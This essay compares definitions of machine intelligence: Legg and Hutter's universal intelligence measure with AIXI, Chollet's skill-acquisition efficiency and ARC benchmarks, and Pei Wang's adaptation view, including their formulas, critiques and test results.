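# Defining intelligence for machines: Legg and Hutter, Chollet, and Pei Wang

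## What a definition of machine intelligence has to settle

Engineers have built computer programs and robots since the mid-twentieth century, but they still do not agree on what "intelligence" means for a machine. Three proposals define it in more detail than most. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two machine learning theorists, equate intelligence with success across all computable environments. The AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), equates it with efficiency in acquiring new skills. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has held since 1995 that it is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources.

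Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the point that a researcher who picks a definition of intelligence also picks what to build. A chess program that works by brute search and learns nothing can count as progress if intelligence is the solving of hard problems, but not if it is learning. Groups with different definitions have trouble agreeing on benchmarks and milestones, and Wang adds that a single project can fail when its design decisions rest on different definitions. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worried that without a more precise definition, researchers would lack reliable ways to tell whether they were getting closer to generally intelligent machines.

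Whether an existing system counts as intelligent can also depend on the definition. One claim is that current systems already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, checked this claim against five families of definitions. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on a ladder of capabilities, a psychological profile or skill acquisition, and the economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that the systems replace human labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so individual verdicts may well have changed since. But the families disagreed about the same systems, so a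 law or contract that uses the term "AGI" is open to the same disagreement.

No experiment can show that one of these definitions is the true one. Wang separates a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from a working definition, which a researcher adopts to guide research. He judges working definitions by four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used for the concept of probability: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. These requirements can conflict. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) retells Carnap's own example, the word "fish", which in everyday use could include whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that was less similar to ordinary usage but far more useful. Wang concedes that researchers weigh the four requirements differently, so two of them can agree on all the facts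 about a machine and still prefer different definitions.

### Seventy-one definitions and one sentence

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter themselves. The definitions vary widely. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." V. A. C. Henmon called it "The capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed," and Lewis Terman "The ability to carry on abstract thinking." Among AI researchers, Marvin Minsky wrote of "the ability to solve hard problems," while Roger Schank held that "Intelligence means getting better over time." A program that solves hard problems but never improves would therefore be intelligent by Minsky's definition but not by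 Schank's.

Legg and Hutter nevertheless find three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They condense these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

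Many of the 71 definitions do not obviously fit. Terman's mentions neither a goal nor an environment, and several others only list faculties such as memory, imagination and judgement. In *Universal Intelligence*, the longer paper that puts the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter (2007) reply that these faculties are implicit, since an agent without them would fail in many environments. They take intelligence to be the *effect* of whatever capacities an agent has. This makes the sentence very general, because it places no condition on how an agent gets its results, and a machine could qualify through capacities that no human has.

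The synthesis leaves out limits on resources, which four of the 18 AI definitions in the collection include. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, ask for appropriate behaviour "within some limits of speed and complexity." David Poole and colleagues mention "finite computation," the inventor Ray Kurzweil speaks of limited resources "including time," and Wang builds his definition around the shortage of knowledge and resources. The concern also appears outside engineering, in a statement with 52 expert signatories that includes the ability to "learn quickly." Under the condensed definition, a machine that thinks for a second and one that thinks for a million years before making the same move deserve the same credit, provided the environment waits. Legg and Hutter left the limits out deliberately. Wang does not call their definition wrong, but he objects that people don't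 usually consider searching through every possibility an intelligent way to solve a problem.

Researchers keep proposing new definitions, and some again account for a system's size or limited resources. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of its full description, program and data together. In October 2026, Djordjevic's *Intelligence as Useful Structure* defined intelligence as a "resource-bounded" capacity to acquire, compress and use internal structure that helps a system predict and control its surroundings. Chen reviews six existing types of definition and proposes another, the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions.

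### Whether a child is as intelligent as an adult

A more basic question is whether intelligence is what someone can already do or their capacity to learn. One definition in the collection, from the psychologist Herbert Woodrow, is "The capacity to acquire capacity." On that view, a person's present abilities are at most evidence of intelligence. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns new things quickly, but the adult can do far more and avoids mistakes, including mistakes of reasoning, that the child will make. Another psychologist, Raymond Cattell, drew a related distinction between fluid intelligence, a general ability to deal with new problems, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and abilities a person has built up. An adolescent may match an adult in fluid intelligence but typically has less crystallized intelligence.

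Legg and Hutter treat the puzzle as a question of time scale. They argue that handling a hard problem immediately mostly takes experience, while handling it eventually may take very little intelligence, since blind trial and error can succeed. So they focus on how quickly an agent adapts, given the constraints of the problem. They illustrate why time scale matters with two agents that receive a score between 0 and 1 at every step. One soon finds a way to earn 0.9 per step and keeps using it. The other explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the totals are about 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at step 640 and leads after that. Comparing the totals at step 100 and at step 1,000 therefore gives opposite rankings.

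So a definition of intelligence has to specify what makes a system intelligent. For Legg and Hutter, it is performance, measured over the whole course of an interaction, so learning quickly raises a system's score. For Woodrow and, in much more detail, Chollet, it is the acquiring of abilities. *On the Measure of Intelligence* calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence." For Wang, it is a principle of operation, the way a system turns its whole history of experience into behaviour, whatever problems it can solve. He sees the opposite of intelligence as an ability that never changes, however impressive. On his view, the child and the adult are presumably the same kind of system with different amounts of experience.

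The choice of definition also affects what people can expect from machines. Wang notes that if intelligence is a set of solvable problems, the machine's set can outgrow the human set without any foreseeable limit. If intelligence is a principle, a machine that follows it may be better than people at particular problems, but people will still understand how it works. He therefore sees little sense in talk of a "superintelligence" beyond human comprehension.

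### Definitions and tests, agents and environments

In Legg and Hutter's usage, a definition states what intelligence is, and a test is a procedure for estimating it. Boring's definition, that intelligence is whatever the tests measure, removes this distinction. That is risky for machines, because a programmer could assemble special-purpose routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies, the usual contents of an IQ test. The program might score respectably and be almost useless for anything else. Legg and Hutter draw a comparison with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, though no one can check for every kind. If they instead defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer to define intelligence as cleanly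 as possible and accept that every test will fall short of the definition. Wang admires the exactness of their definition but is less willing to accept that gap, because he thinks a working definition also has to guide the people who build the system.

To make their sentence precise, Legg and Hutter use a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from rewards. An agent, the system being judged, sends actions to an environment, which is everything it interacts with. The environment sends back observations and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. The reward takes the place of instructions, as food does when someone trains an animal.

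Their example is a game in which an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed. The agent then sees how the coins land and keeps both if it guessed correctly. With fair coins, a guess of one head wins half the time, and a guess of zero or two wins a quarter of the time. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up on 81% of tosses. An agent that tallies the results will switch its guess to two, while an agent with a fixed rule will keep guessing one. The framework describes only what the agent and its environment exchange, and leaves open how either works inside.

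### Measuring simplicity by program length

Both Legg and Hutter and Chollet need a way to say how simple or complicated something is, and both take it from the theory of computation. A universal computer is one that can imitate any other computer, given a suitable program and enough memory. Choose one such machine $U$, the reference machine, and write its programs as strings of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$ is the length $l(p)$ of the shortest program $p$ that makes the machine output $x$:

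$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple. A program that prints it needs only a loop and the number one trillion, which takes about 40 bits to write down. If you toss a coin a trillion times and record the results as zeros and ones, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. This is because there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-20}$ programs shorter than $n-20$ bits. Each program produces at most one string, so fewer than one string in a million can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string.

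The value of $K$ depends on the reference machine, but switching to another machine adds at most a constant, the length of the program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. Legg and Hutter expect this constant to be small for reasonable machines. In addition, no program can compute $K$ in general. Finding the shortest program would require running the short candidates, some of which never stop, and no general method can identify those.

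### Three systems to judge

Definitions are easiest to compare on cases where they might come apart, and three systems serve well for this.

One is a look-up table that stores a good response to every input it could receive. The philosopher Ned Block proposed it in 1981 as an objection to the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a human. The machine only looks up the right entry. Choi calculates the table's size for conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are $10^{400}$ possible conversations, and at roughly 1,300 bits per response the table takes about $10^{403}$ bits. The observable universe contains around $10^{80}$ atoms, so nobody will ever build the table. But it is logically possible, and it shows that a machine could behave well without working out what to do.

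AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter devised, is at the other extreme and works out every action anew. Before each action, it considers every computable environment consistent with its history so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then runs through all the possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI exists only as mathematics because the weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no computer can calculate in general, even with unlimited power.

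The remaining system, a large language model of 2026, is real. Its makers adjust about $10^{12}$ numerical parameters, the figure Choi uses, until the model predicts a vast body of text well, then leave them fixed in ordinary use. The model produces an answer one word or word fragment at a time, each time applying the same network to all the text so far, which serves as its scratchpad. After training on far more text than any person could read, it can do a great many tasks, including ones nobody listed in advance. What it picks up during a conversation is held in the scratchpad and is lost afterwards unless someone saves it and feeds it back in.

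## Legg and Hutter: success across all computable environments

The one-sentence definition that Legg and Hutter distilled doesn't specify what counts as achieving a goal, which environments belong in the "wide range", or how to combine the results. Their formula does:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that qualify. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon$, is the sum of its expected rewards across all environments in $E$, each weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

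### Rewards, environments and weights

Legg and Hutter make the goal part of the environment because an agent that set its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever. They compare this to a person taking drugs.

Rewards can keep arriving without end, so their sum could be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward by a fixed factor below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Whatever the horizon, some tasks require a longer one. Looking five steps ahead, for example, is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Each choice of factor would also give a different measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. $V$ then always lies between 0 and 1, and each environment determines how much early rewards count relative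 to late ones.

$E$ contains every environment of this kind that a computer program could simulate. An environment may behave randomly, as in the coin-guessing game, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. Legg and Hutter argue that no known law of physics falls outside this class. A larger class would include environments with no finite description, and nobody could test an agent in those on a computer.

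There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. In the formula, the weight halves with every additional bit of complexity. This is meant to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests implicitly do the same. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which counts as correct only because the rule behind it is simpler than other rules that fit. For example, the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58.

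Occam's razor can fail in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to one $10 note after another, asks "Yes or No?", and hands over the note whenever the player says yes. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player will keep saying yes. But in the 13th round, the questioner shoots a player who says yes. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. The sensible player still scores higher on average, because games in which "yes" keeps earning money are simpler and so carry more weight in the measure.

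Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity, not difficulty. An environment could have very intricate workings and still give the full reward whatever the agent does, which makes it complex but trivially easy. A problem is difficult, in their sense, if even its simplest good solution is complex. But an agent in an unfamiliar environment applies Occam's razor to hypotheses about how the environment works, not to solutions. A measure that rewards the use of Occam's razor therefore has to use the complexity of the environment itself, and it gives no extra credit for solving a hard problem as such.

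### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter test the formula on agents whose ranking seems fairly obvious. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, at least among agents that don't deliberately fail. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low. It plays chess extremely well but can do nothing else, and chess is complex enough to have only a small weight in the formula.

Legg and Hutter rank a very basic learner above Deep Blue. It keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation, picks the action with the highest average 90% of the time, and otherwise acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit simple regularities in a great many environments. But it fails in an environment that gives a reward only when the agent switches between two actions, because it doesn't relate its current action to its previous one. A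 learner that remembers two steps can make this connection, so it ranks higher.

A learner that also plans two steps ahead ranks higher still. Legg and Hutter's example is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward at every step, while climbing gives none but leads to a larger reward on the way down. Over two steps, climbing and sliding gives more than five times the reward of resting. An agent that considers only its next reward will mostly stay at the bottom.

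AIXI scores highest by construction, because it maximises expected reward under the same weights that the measure uses. Its top score isn't independent evidence for the measure, because Legg and Hutter derived $\Upsilon$ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations. They concede that it is usually hard to prove how more complex agents rank. They also don't know where humans would rank, and suggest that people may not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because human brains are specialised for human senses.

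### How a change of machine can reverse a ranking

The weights depend on the reference machine, the universal computer whose programs define complexity. Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist scores 1 in environment 3 and 0 in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.5 in all three.

| | Complexity on machine A | Weight on A | Complexity on machine B | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
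| Environment 1 | 2 | 0.250 | 7 | 0.008 |
| Environment 2 | 4 | 0.063 | 9 | 0.002 |
| Environment 3 | 6 | 0.016 | 1 | 0.500 |
| **Specialist's total** | | **0.016** | | **0.500** |
| **Generalist's total** | | **0.164** | | **0.255** |

The generalist scores ten times as much as the specialist on machine A, but about half as much on machine B. The agents and environments are the same on both machines, and no environment's complexity differs by more than 5 bits. A 5-bit difference hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a long string, but in this formula complexity is an exponent, so 5 bits change an environment's weight by a factor of 32.

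Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents. They proposed allowing only simple machines and expected that switching between them would make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

Eight years later, Hutter co-wrote what is probably the most damaging analysis of his own measure. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) define an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to "heaven", the maximum reward forever. They then set the weights so that this environment has, for example, 99% of the total. AIXI, which still uses its old weights, scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The weights of all other environments are divided by 100, which keeps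 their proportions the same and is equivalent to adding fewer than seven bits to each environment's complexity.

Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI can score badly on the unchanged measure if it starts from bad weights. For any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions that a program could follow), however foolish, most of the weight can go to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again once it deviates. AIXI will then stick to the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from it. It never learns that deviating would not end its rewards, because it would have to deviate to find out. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for every correctly predicted bit, AIXI could get stuck with a policy that is right a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing. With such weights, AIXI can come arbitrarily close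 to the lowest possible score on the original measure. Conversely, for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some choice of reference machine for the measure gives it a score arbitrarily close to the highest possible.

Pure prediction doesn't have this problem because a predictor receives the right answer whatever it guessed, so changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. An acting agent observes only the consequences of the actions it took. An extra drive to explore would help, but Leike and Hutter note that the agent would then have to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be damaging or dangerous.

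Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". In theory this is right, since one can justify almost any ranking by choosing a suitable reference machine. The conclusion doesn't quite refute the 2007 reply, which concerned only simple machines, and they call the machines behind their worst cases unnatural. But the reply was an unproven expectation, and nobody has a good definition of a natural machine. One could require short translation programs to and from some trusted machine, but the choice of trusted machine would be just as arbitrary. Universal intelligence is therefore best understood as a family of measures, one per reference machine. Large gaps between agents probably remain after a switch between ordinary programming languages, while small ones may not.

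### Objections to the razor and to the framework

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They consider "simplicity" a vague word that people interpret very differently, and they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real.

The charge of vagueness seems weak, because program length is exact once someone has chosen the machine, but the charge about likelihood is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter support Occam's razor mainly by noting that people generally consider it rational and that IQ tests reward it. Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable, because infinitely many weights can have a finite total only if they shrink toward zero, and only finitely many environments lie below any given complexity. But this doesn't show that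 the weight should halve with each extra bit, or that a 4-bit environment should outweigh a 6-bit one. A defender could say that the weights describe what a test should reward, not what the world is like, but then a high score is weaker evidence that an agent would do well in the real world.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects that the measure treats intelligence as a property of software alone. A system's success depends on its software, on the hardware that turns the software into behaviour, and on the environment, which includes the people who judge the result. Changing the hardware can change the outcome, so Bennett considers claims about success based on software alone pointless. He calls the mistake "computational dualism" because he thinks AI researchers have given the Turing machine the role Descartes gave the pineal gland, that of mediating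 between mind and body.

This criticism is only partly fair. Legg and Hutter define an agent as any function from histories to actions, and they explicitly allow it to be a human pressing buttons, so a robot's body could count as part of the agent. But agent and environment take turns, so slow hardware doesn't lower the agent's score. And the complexity of an environment still depends on the choice of a reference machine that is part of neither the agent nor the environment.

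### Attempts at a test

Because no program can compute $K$, a practical test of universal intelligence needs a substitute.

A related test, the C-test, predates Legg and Hutter's definition. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced it in 1998. Test-takers continue letter sequences such as "a, d, g, j", where the next letter is m. A harder sequence, "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, so the next letter is g. Instead of $K$, the test uses a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and, unlike $K$, is computable. Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test by 2007. Their main criticism was that the test is passive, because the people or machines taking it only have to spot patterns, not explore or act.

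Legg and Veness built an interactive test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, which uses random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as environments. A program of $n$ bits is generated with probability $2^{-n}$, so the sampling favors short programs without anyone having to compute $K$. Each program reads the agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for too long and ran each remaining one twice, once with the sign of the rewards reversed, so that a random agent averages zero.

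They tested six agents, all but one on 10,000 samples. In runs of 100,000 steps, the random agent came last, followed by one that tracks only the average reward of each action. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that also uses observations, did better, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, came first. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Small changes to the reference machine, such as using a different number of tape symbols, had little effect on the results.

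Legg and Veness had expected this order, so the test passed a basic check. But it didn't settle any ranking that was in doubt, and they tried only variants of one language. They describe the dependence on the reference machine as perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure.

In October 2026, *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) introduced a version of the C-test for language models. It uses a language model as the reference machine, so the "programs" are prompts in English. The length of a prompt is the number of bits needed to encode it, based on the probabilities the model assigns to its words given the start of the sequence. The difficulty of an item is this length plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or word fragments) the model processes to reach the answer. For example, the sequence "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro"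 has a short program, "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". This measure deliberately includes human culture, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted one that was free of any particular culture.

Another model generated 151 sequences, and Hernández-Orallo's procedure kept 51. It removed sequences that had inconsistent output or an equally simple alternative continuation, and those that the small reference model, Qwen3-14B, could not continue even with a hint. Twelve models then had to give the next five terms of each remaining sequence. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models' estimated abilities correlated at 0.76 with an index that combines many other benchmarks. For the strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted success rate drops below a third at a difficulty of about 190 bits, and the hardest sequence has a difficulty of 380 bits. A weak model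 can therefore help produce problems that much stronger models usually fail.

But only ten of the items exceed 190 bits, and the character count of the original rule predicted success nearly as well (−0.68). The choice of reference machine mattered here too. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, only 32 items remained, and the correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol weakened to −0.27. The new test is passive, like the original.

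Legg and Hutter still use the theory behind the measure. Both helped write *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. The report places machines on a continuum of intelligence that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence, roughly a system more capable than large organisations of humans, to "Universal AI". The theory formally defines the upper end of this continuum, but the report bases its projections of progress on trends in computing power, algorithmic efficiency and benchmarks. Leike and Hutter's results suggest that even the upper end depends on the choice of reference machine.

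### How the three systems score

AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own reference machine, but it can score close to zero if the measure uses a reference machine chosen to make it fail.

A look-up table that handles only conversation, like the one in Block's argument, would probably score low for the same reason Deep Blue would. But Leike and Hutter prove that a table covering every kind of environment can score arbitrarily close to AIXI if it lists AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period. This is because later rewards count for very little in their version of the measure. The table would be finite, although no program could work out AIXI's actions in general to fill it in.

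Legg and Hutter accept this result. They write that they "simply do not care whether the agent is efficient" or relies on a gigantic table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. They reject Block's premise that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers because their aim is to build powerful and flexible machines, but this doesn't show that the premise is wrong. They make a similar argument about understanding, which they say has no practical importance unless it affects performance, in which case the measure already includes it.

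The large language model has no known score. It counts as an agent, and its size and training data don't count against it. It can do so many different things that it should rank far above Deep Blue. But the measure gives most weight to environments with very short programs, which may look nothing like the tasks people give to language models. Legg and Veness inspected some of their random environments and found many of those with programs of around 30 symbols incomprehensible. A language model would have to learn from rewards alone how to act in such an environment, and would lose track of early evidence once the interaction no longer fit in its scratchpad. Whether it would do this better than MC-AIXI is an open question, and the answer could depend on the programming language the testers use to write the environments.

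## Chollet: efficiency in acquiring new skills

Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence has to consider whether an agent's results come from learning or from a gigantic lookup table, a distinction Legg and Hutter do not make. His reason is that developers can produce skill at almost any task without making a machine that could learn a different one.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* describes two ways to give a machine skill. One is to build in knowledge. A programmer uses intelligence to work out the answer to an IQ question and turn it into code, but Chollet considers the code no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes down a proof. The other is to add training data. A program could store situations along with good actions, and handle a new situation by copying the action from the most similar stored one. It would barely generalize, yet with unlimited data it could "solve"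 any video game.

Chollet's real-life example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years' worth of play, and it beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's 100-plus characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, presumably with abilities that also work for other things. We can't infer the same about Deep Blue from its victories.

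### Systems and skill programs

Chollet therefore separates an intelligent system from the skill programs it produces, each of which handles one task. If an engineer trains a neural network to play a game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program.

Each task has a training phase and an evaluation phase. In training, the system's current skill program responds to a situation, the task returns feedback, and the system updates itself and writes a new program. In evaluation, the system no longer takes part, and its final program, now fixed, responds to new situations. The program's average score in evaluation is its skill. For each task, the evaluator chooses the level of skill that counts as solving it.

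Chollet calls the split between training and evaluation a conceptual device. The split is artificial, because a person taking an exam keeps learning during it. For simplicity, Chollet also assumes that the system starts each task with only what its developers built in.

### The formula

Let $S$ be the shortest program that solves a task, and let $K(S)$ be its Kolmogorov complexity in bits. $K(S \mid x)$ is the number of bits still needed to produce $S$ given $x$.

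Priors are the share of the solution that the initial system already contains:

$$P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid \text{system})}{K(S)}$$

Only relevant knowledge counts, so a chess database adds almost nothing to a system's priors for driving.

Experience, $E$, is the relevant new information the system receives in training. It is calculated by adding up how much the latest data at each step reduces the number of bits still missing, then dividing the total by $K(S)$. If a fast learner absorbs everything in 10 steps, another 90 steps of the same material add nothing to its experience, whereas all 100 steps count for a slow learner that needs them.

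For generalization difficulty, let $R$ be the shortest program that performs perfectly in training:

$$GD = \frac{K(S \mid R, \text{system})}{K(S)}$$

This is the share of the solution that is still missing given both $R$ and the initial system. Chollet describes it as the fraction of the solution "explained by" the training solution and the system, but his formula gives the unexplained fraction. He must mean the formula, because he also writes that a task has zero difficulty if the training solution already works in evaluation.

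The intelligence of a system over a set of tasks, its scope, is then

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

where $\omega_T$ is the value placed on task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the skill threshold, and $p_C$ is the probability of a curriculum $C$, meaning one possible course of training. The sum includes only curricula that end in success, so a system that reaches the threshold half the time gets about half the credit.

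As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two systems always reach the same threshold on one task of the same value:

| | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| System B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

System B started with four-fifths of the solution. An observer who saw only the training would call B the faster learner, because it needed less than a third of A's experience. But B's priors lower its score in two ways, by increasing the denominator and by limiting the numerator. Only a fifth of the solution was missing at the start, so B's generalization difficulty can't be much above 0.2.

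### Why the shortest program may fail

Chollet's measure gives no credit for a task if the simplest program that fits the training data also works later. This seems to go against Occam's razor, and he defends it with an example. A system has to label points on a line, and is given that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest programs that fits both points labels any number above zero "true" and the rest "false". The next point, −0.1, is "true", so this program gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the "true" point and 0.65 from the "false" one.

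If the label of −0.1 had been "false", the short program would have been right and the longer one wrong. The example shows that the shortest program can fail, which Legg and Hutter also accept, but it doesn't show that storing data is generally better. Chollet's broader point is more convincing, that the shortest program leaves out any information it doesn't need to fit past data, and some of that information may matter later.

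But the formula treats $R$ as given, so a system gets no credit for finding it. Suppose a system discovers a simple law behind a large and confusing set of measurements, and the law also fits every later measurement. The training solution and the final solution are then the same program, so the generalization difficulty and the score are both zero. Many people would consider such a discovery a clear case of intelligence.

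### A human frame of reference

Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that doesn't depend on human interests. Chollet thinks AI researchers should measure machines against humans, on tasks that matter to humans.

Chollet compares the mind to the body. Human bodies evolved for life on the savanna but can also climb Everest and play basketball. This makes them remarkably general, but they would still be useless in the atmosphere of Jupiter. The mind has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They handle puzzles in two dimensions well, in three dimensions less well, and in four hardly at all.

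Chollet also cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all optimization methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem. This doesn't refute Legg and Hutter, because the theorem gives every problem the same weight, as Chollet notes, while they give simple environments more. His stronger argument is the practical one that researchers can check whether a test predicts anything useful only by comparing it with activities that people understand and value.

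The drawback is that someone has to choose the values $\omega_T$. If one system is efficient at learning games and another at learning languages, the choice determines which is more intelligent. Chollet writes that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective", the same words that Leike and Hutter used to criticize universal intelligence. But people can inspect and argue about a list of tasks and values more easily than the choice of a reference machine.

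The choice of reference machine still affects Chollet's measure, but usually much less. The 5-bit difference changed an environment's weight 32-fold in universal intelligence, but it changes the shares for a 1,000-bit solution by only about half a percentage point.

Chollet's measure, like universal intelligence, is uncomputable. Applying it also requires working out how much of a solution the system already contained, which is difficult for a large language model whose training data outsiders can't inspect.

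### ARC as a practical substitute

Along with the formula, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1). It has 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that he kept private. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with three attempts and no credit for a nearly correct answer.

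The puzzles are designed to hold priors and experience constant, so that nobody has to measure them. Every test-taker gets the same few demonstrations. The puzzles assume only "core knowledge", which some developmental psychologists believe is innate. It includes the ideas that objects persist and influence each other by contact and that some things pursue goals, along with basic counting and geometry. The puzzles use no language or cultural symbols.

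Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that he had not quantified the puzzles' generalization difficulty or shown that success predicts anything outside the test. He also warned that a shortcut might exist.

Progress on ARC was slow at first. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the benchmarks. In its 2024 competition, methods that kept training a model during the test reached 53.5%. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, then scored 87.5% on another set of hidden puzzles. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a critique, asked whether the score was evidence of o3's intelligence or of a limitation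 of the benchmark.

The original benchmark was open to some doubt because, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most of its puzzles need only one or two reasoning steps, and brute-force search can succeed with enough computing power. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required longer chains of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the originals.

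Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 scored 3.0% on the new version in May 2025. They treat scores below 5% as noise, so o3 had essentially failed. Eighteen months later, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%.

Some of this gain may come from training on ARC data or similar puzzles rather than from greater efficiency in acquiring skills. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred correctly to ARC's colours, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It also describes how a developer could exploit the format, deliberately or not, by having a model generate similar puzzles, checking its solutions automatically, training it on the successful reasoning,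 and repeating this millions of times.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the counting of actions

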